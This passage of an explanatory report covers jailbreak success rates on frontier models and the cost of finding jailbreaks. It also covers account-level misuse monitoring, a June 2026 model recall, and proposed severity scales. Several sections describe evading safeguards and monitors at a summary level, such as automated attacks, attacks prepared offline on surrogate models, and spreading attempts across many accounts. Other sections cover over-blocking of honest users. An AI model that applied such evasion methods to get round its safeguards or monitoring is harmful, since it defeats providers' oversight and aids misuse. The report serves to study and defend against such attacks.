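| TAP, repeated revision | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP and TAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed disguises had almost stopped working. Franco made about 47,000 attempts with them on each model, and 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. TAP, a program published in 2023, had a success rate about 50 times as high on Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as high on Fable 5. It usually succeeded in its first or second step.

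Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, a minor update, was easier to jailbreak than either. Part of the gap between the two Fable models may come from how often they answered, because an empty reply can't be harmful and Fable 5 gave no answer to about 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a fairly small difference. PAP's success rate still rose from 0.7% to 9.5%, which the difference in answer rates can't explain.

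Franco also used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates across the board, but TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. That is reasonable evidence that the update itself changed something, though a stronger attacker might help PAP more than TAP, because PAP gets only one try. Franco hasn't rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker, and he considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The fall in the child-safety figure suggests that Anthropic may have fixed one weakness while introducing another, so a company can't assume that test results from the previous version still hold after an update.

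These rates leave out the filters and monitoring that a product may add. They also average over many subjects, most of which Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not designed to cover.

### Attacker effort

When every system eventually breaks, a yes-or-no verdict becomes less informative. Testers can instead measure how much working time, how many queries or how much computing power an attack takes. In one task of the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the MELON defence cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average instead of 9. MELON still counts as broken, but it made attacks on that model much harder. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, it didn't help at all.

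The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Between the two systems it compared, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the extra time reflects only the difficulty of finding one. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

Not all providers have seen this increase. In his talk, Davies said that some providers' latest models took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. He credits the providers' investment in safeguards, not more intelligent models. In data from another public competition, a model's score on GPQA explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

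Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill and what they already know. The 10-minute result came from a publicly known attack, so it mostly measured how long the expert took to find and apply it. If the 7-hour attack had been public, the next person might have needed only minutes too. Automation also changes the measure, because it can let an attacker use queries and computing power in place of many expert hours. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

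#### Why a higher cost can count as success

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 900 would give up within an hour, 90 would try for up to five hours, and 10 would continue for weeks. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes, nearly all of them succeed. If it takes seven hours, only the last 10 do. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a defence that can be broken might still prevent most misuse.

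The argument is weaker if the 10 remaining attackers are also the most dangerous, or if one of them publishes the jailbreak for the other 990. It is stronger for biological weapons than for insults, because building a weapon is a long technical project that needs a jailbreak that keeps working.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so somebody will eventually release one without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which gives governments and others time to prepare and people time to put the same ability to good use.

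The length of that buffer depends partly on open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. The institute cites outside estimates that these models trail the best closed models by four to eight months. If that gap holds, safeguards on a closed model would provide roughly four to eight months before a similar ability became available without them, however many hours a jailbreak took.

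## Monitoring and repairing a model in use

When an expert spends seven hours looking for a jailbreak in a closed model, the provider can see every attempt, including the failures, because the model runs on the provider's computers. One blocked message is weak evidence of an attack, since safeguards also block honest users, but a few hundred from the same account are hard to explain as honest use. A provider can therefore look for attackers as well as individual attacks, and fix the weaknesses those attackers find.

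### Adding up flags across an account

The classifiers described earlier judge one exchange at a time. A monitoring system can also count the flags on each account and act when there are too many.

Suppose the bookshop's detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary questions and correctly flags 78% of attempts to get an ending. The shop reviews any account that collects five flags in a month. An honest customer who asks 50 questions a month has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of reaching five flags. A customer who makes 50 attempts to get an ending collects about 39. If that customer finds a disguise that cuts the detection rate to 20%, 50 attempts will still produce at least five flags 98% of the time.

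The calculation treats flags as independent, which makes the shop's monitoring look better than it is. False alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a critic who writes about endings or, in real life, a biologist or a security engineer. An attacker can also open 50 accounts and make one attempt from each, so that no account gets a second flag. To catch this, the shop has to link accounts, for example by payment details or similar wording.

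An early Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, already describes tracking each user's violations, with thresholds that trigger automated action and human review of difficult cases. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer way of flagging violations, in which Claude assesses each conversation just after it responds. Claude records the type of harm, whether it refused and how urgently a person should look, and gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

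On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

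When misuse is rare, a system that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations still produces mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, the system flags 780 of those and about 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. That is far too low to justify automatic bans, and Anthropic uses the flags for review. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system doesn't block anything itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can miss harm when users try to get around it. A user who has persuaded Claude that a request is harmless may also have persuaded it not to flag the conversation.

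### Attacks that leave traces and attacks that don't

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports an automated attack that defeated two classifiers in use at Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack needed more than 600,000 queries against each classifier, so it set off very many flags. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it thinks an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. It recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across their traffic, because better classifiers for single exchanges may not be enough.

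An attacker who prepares on a surrogate model leaves no such trail. Jain and colleagues estimate that the 2023 suffix search took 513,000 model evaluations, a similar amount of searching, but these ran on the attacker's own machines. The provider sees nothing until the attacker uses the finished suffix, and may not notice even then if the suffix works the first time and no classifier catches it.

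How much of this advantage the attacker keeps depends on how well attacks transfer. If each suffix prepared on a surrogate has a chance q of working on the closed model, the attacker will fail (1 − q)/q times on average before the first success. In 2023, suffixes from Vicuna reached a 34.5% success rate on GPT-4, which corresponds to about two failures, too few for anyone to notice. At 1%, the average is 99 failures. Suffixes can also fail for a shared reason, in which case the attacker may need many more attempts or never succeed. A model that resists transferred attacks therefore forces attackers to do more of their searching where the provider can see it.

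Building a better surrogate can also leave traces. Distilling the target, as Angell and colleagues did, requires no harmful requests, so misuse filters won't catch it, but it requires many of the target's answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that others copy Claude this way on an industrial scale. Anthropic also says the protections in its November model, Fable 5.2, cut the data that copiers collected by 90% to 99%. It says it worries that others will reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards, but the same protections should also make it harder to build a good surrogate.

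### Retention, bounties and bans

When an attack is prepared offline, the provider often has to trace its use after someone discovers the jailbreak, by searching stored conversations to see who has used it and for what. The search can only cover conversations the provider has kept. If it keeps them for 30 days and learns of a jailbreak 45 days after its first use, the records of the first 15 days of misuse are gone.

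Anthropic required 30-day data retention for use of Fable 5. Some businesses don't allow their suppliers to keep any data, and Anthropic acknowledged that the rule caused real problems with customers. It later responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 23 November 2026. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the conversations stay in storage the customer controls while an automated system looks for misuse across many requests. When the system finds something, it opens a case for the customer's own security team, which reviews the transcripts and reports back. Anthropic gets information about the case but can't read the conversations.

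*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system aimed at misuse spread across many requests. Anthropic's example is an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the tasks among several AI agents, so that each request could look harmless. Leaving the review to the customer should work well when the culprit is a rogue employee or somebody with a stolen login, but less well if the customer is the attacker.

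Providers also learn about jailbreaks from people who find and report them. Anthropic's paid tests of its classifiers were one kind of bug bounty, and in mid-2026 it opened another on HackerOne for ways of getting Fable 5 to help with hacking. A bounty can reveal an attack before anyone has misused it, which monitoring can't do. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found, although the companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Bans may make this worse, because a researcher probing a model for weaknesses looks much like an attacker, and an account-level system could easily lock out both.

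Banning an account barely hinders an attacker who already has a working jailbreak, because they can open another account. An attacker still searching for a jailbreak may need many accounts. If the search takes 600,000 queries, half of them are flagged, and the provider bans an account after 50 flags, the attacker needs 6,000 accounts. The flag rate and ban threshold here are invented, but any reasonable values give a large number.

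### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic considers the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so it was fit for general release only with the safeguards.

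The classifiers sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic described in detail after the events of June.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
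| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but still block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities | Allow |

Anthropic's term "safety margin" covers the blocked share of the low-risk category and some benign requests blocked by mistake. The margin works like a low blocking threshold. Suppose the bookshop's filter scores each message from 0 to 1, and a plain request for an ending scores 0.6. A customer finds a wording that lowers the score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the reworded request gets through at 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 still blocks it but also blocks an innocent question about detective novels that scores 0.35.

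The margin therefore keeps weak jailbreaks from reaching dangerous requests, but it also blocks some requests from honest users. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained. A jailbreak that gets only partway through the margin unblocks requests that Anthropic never thought very dangerous. But people outside the company can't easily tell where the margin ends, so any bypass may look to them like a failure of the safeguards.

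### The June 2026 recall

Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. They prompted Fable 5 directly rather than optimising an attack on a surrogate model. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, so a filter for adversarial suffixes would not have caught it.

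The US government learned of the report and, on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In the earlier calculation of how many attacks are open at once, withdrawal is the quickest possible patch because it closes every jailbreak, known and unknown, but it also ends all legitimate use.

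#### The government's concern

The government cited national security authorities but, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, gave no details of its concern in the letter, so its case has to be inferred. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and only safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release openly. Government bodies, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, yet within three days of it the government knew of a way past them. Nobody could be sure that day how much further the technique might go, and if it went far, leaving the model online while people found out would have been a serious mistake.

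#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied but called the finding narrow. The vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and less capable models could find them too. All eight other models Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the report covered only what the Amazon researchers asked for, and somebody else could have used the same approach on harder targets. Anthropic also ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they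 were extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's summary of the centre's view.

Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that every provider's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models because of them would halt nearly all new releases. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that it had jailbroken every model it had tested, which supports the first part of this argument. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

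#### Moussouris's argument

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, went further than Anthropic, which had shown her the report but, she said, wasn't paying her. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), she argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, part of the "find, fix, and test loop" that defenders run every day, and that removing that ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and testing the fixes. If she is right, there was little to repair, and any repair would mostly hurt defenders.

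Her argument is strongest for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Testing is harder to classify, because a program that proves a flaw is real can also be the first draft of an attack. Anthropic puts fixing a known flaw at the harmless end of its scale and writing exploits in the second most dangerous group, so a defender who finds, tests and fixes a flaw does work that spans most of that scale.

### The repair and the loosening that followed

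Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The new classifier is a technique fix. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic gave no success rate for variants. Anthropic did say that the classifier causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris's argument implies. Each false alarm disrupts the user less than an outright refusal would, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

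Independent testing soon after the repair was encouraging. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by FAR.AI on 29 July 2026, reports attempts to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attempts, but jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

Anthropic then loosened the safeguards in stages.

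| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with the new classifier | More false alarms in routine coding |
| 7 August | Narrower biology safeguards | About 85% fewer biology requests passed to a weaker model |
| September | Fable 5.1 may find vulnerabilities but not write exploits | 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than 5.1 |

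The August figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the September figure from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and the November figures from Help Net Security's reporting. The two cybersecurity reductions don't measure quite the same thing, since the first covers only false alarms and the second covers all blocks. If they did, together they would leave about 16% of the original blocks (0.4 × 0.4). Even with this mismatch, the total reduction is clearly large.

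The September change matters most for the argument in June because Anthropic deliberately allowed vulnerability finding, which was much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do less than three months earlier. This suggests that Moussouris was largely right about vulnerability finding, though Anthropic kept the block on exploits. It also means that a repair made under pressure can be too broad, and that a provider may spend months narrowing it.

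Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. FAR.AI's July result came before both models, so it can't confirm this. Franco tested without the product's filters and found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, so the looser classifiers may also have had to stop more attacks.

### Deciding which jailbreaks need an urgent fix

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria. It began drafting the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

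| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

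In the July draft, the scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying a preliminary fix as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

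A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw first would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The July 2023 suffixes show how much a rating depends on capability gain. They worked on many subjects, needed no skill once published and were in the newspapers, so they would rate as serious on the other three criteria. But if they produced only things anyone could look up, such as hot-wiring instructions, their capability gain was zero, and they would be rated informational on a scale of this kind. That fits the companies' relaxed response at the time. On Anthropic's account of June 2026, the Amazon technique would also score zero or close to it.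 The government evidently wasn't ready to accept that account on 12 June, and a scoring system wouldn't have settled the matter, because the two sides would have disagreed about the capability gain.

Other scales weigh things differently. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses the following score in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

Score = 10 × (0.25·BV + 0.15·BM + 0.3·RT + 0.3·FD)

0DIN's score combines four values, each from 0 to 1. BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique beats, BM is the share of tested models it beats, RT is how well it carries across subjects, and FD is how dangerous the output is. If RT and FD are both 0.5, a technique that beats eight of ten models, including at least one from each of five vendors, scores 6.7, and one that beats a single model scores 3.65. Transfer across vendors therefore makes a jailbreak considerably worse on this scale.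 On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak can be less serious when other vendors' models have similar abilities, because the attacker gains less from it. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding whom to warn, and Anthropic's for deciding how quickly one company has to act.

Work on a common scale has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*). Version 1.0 of the forum's framework came out in November 2026 and scores four components from 0 to 3. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard severity rating for software vulnerabilities. The forum set a deadline of 21 December for comments, and the framework isn't yet meant to be relied on.

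Any such scale needs a rule for what counts as already available to attackers. If Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can be jailbroken for under $300, attackers arguably have easy access to their abilities, and a jailbreak of a better-defended model adds only what those two can't do. A company could then give jailbreaks of its own models a lower score because its competitors' safeguards are weak.
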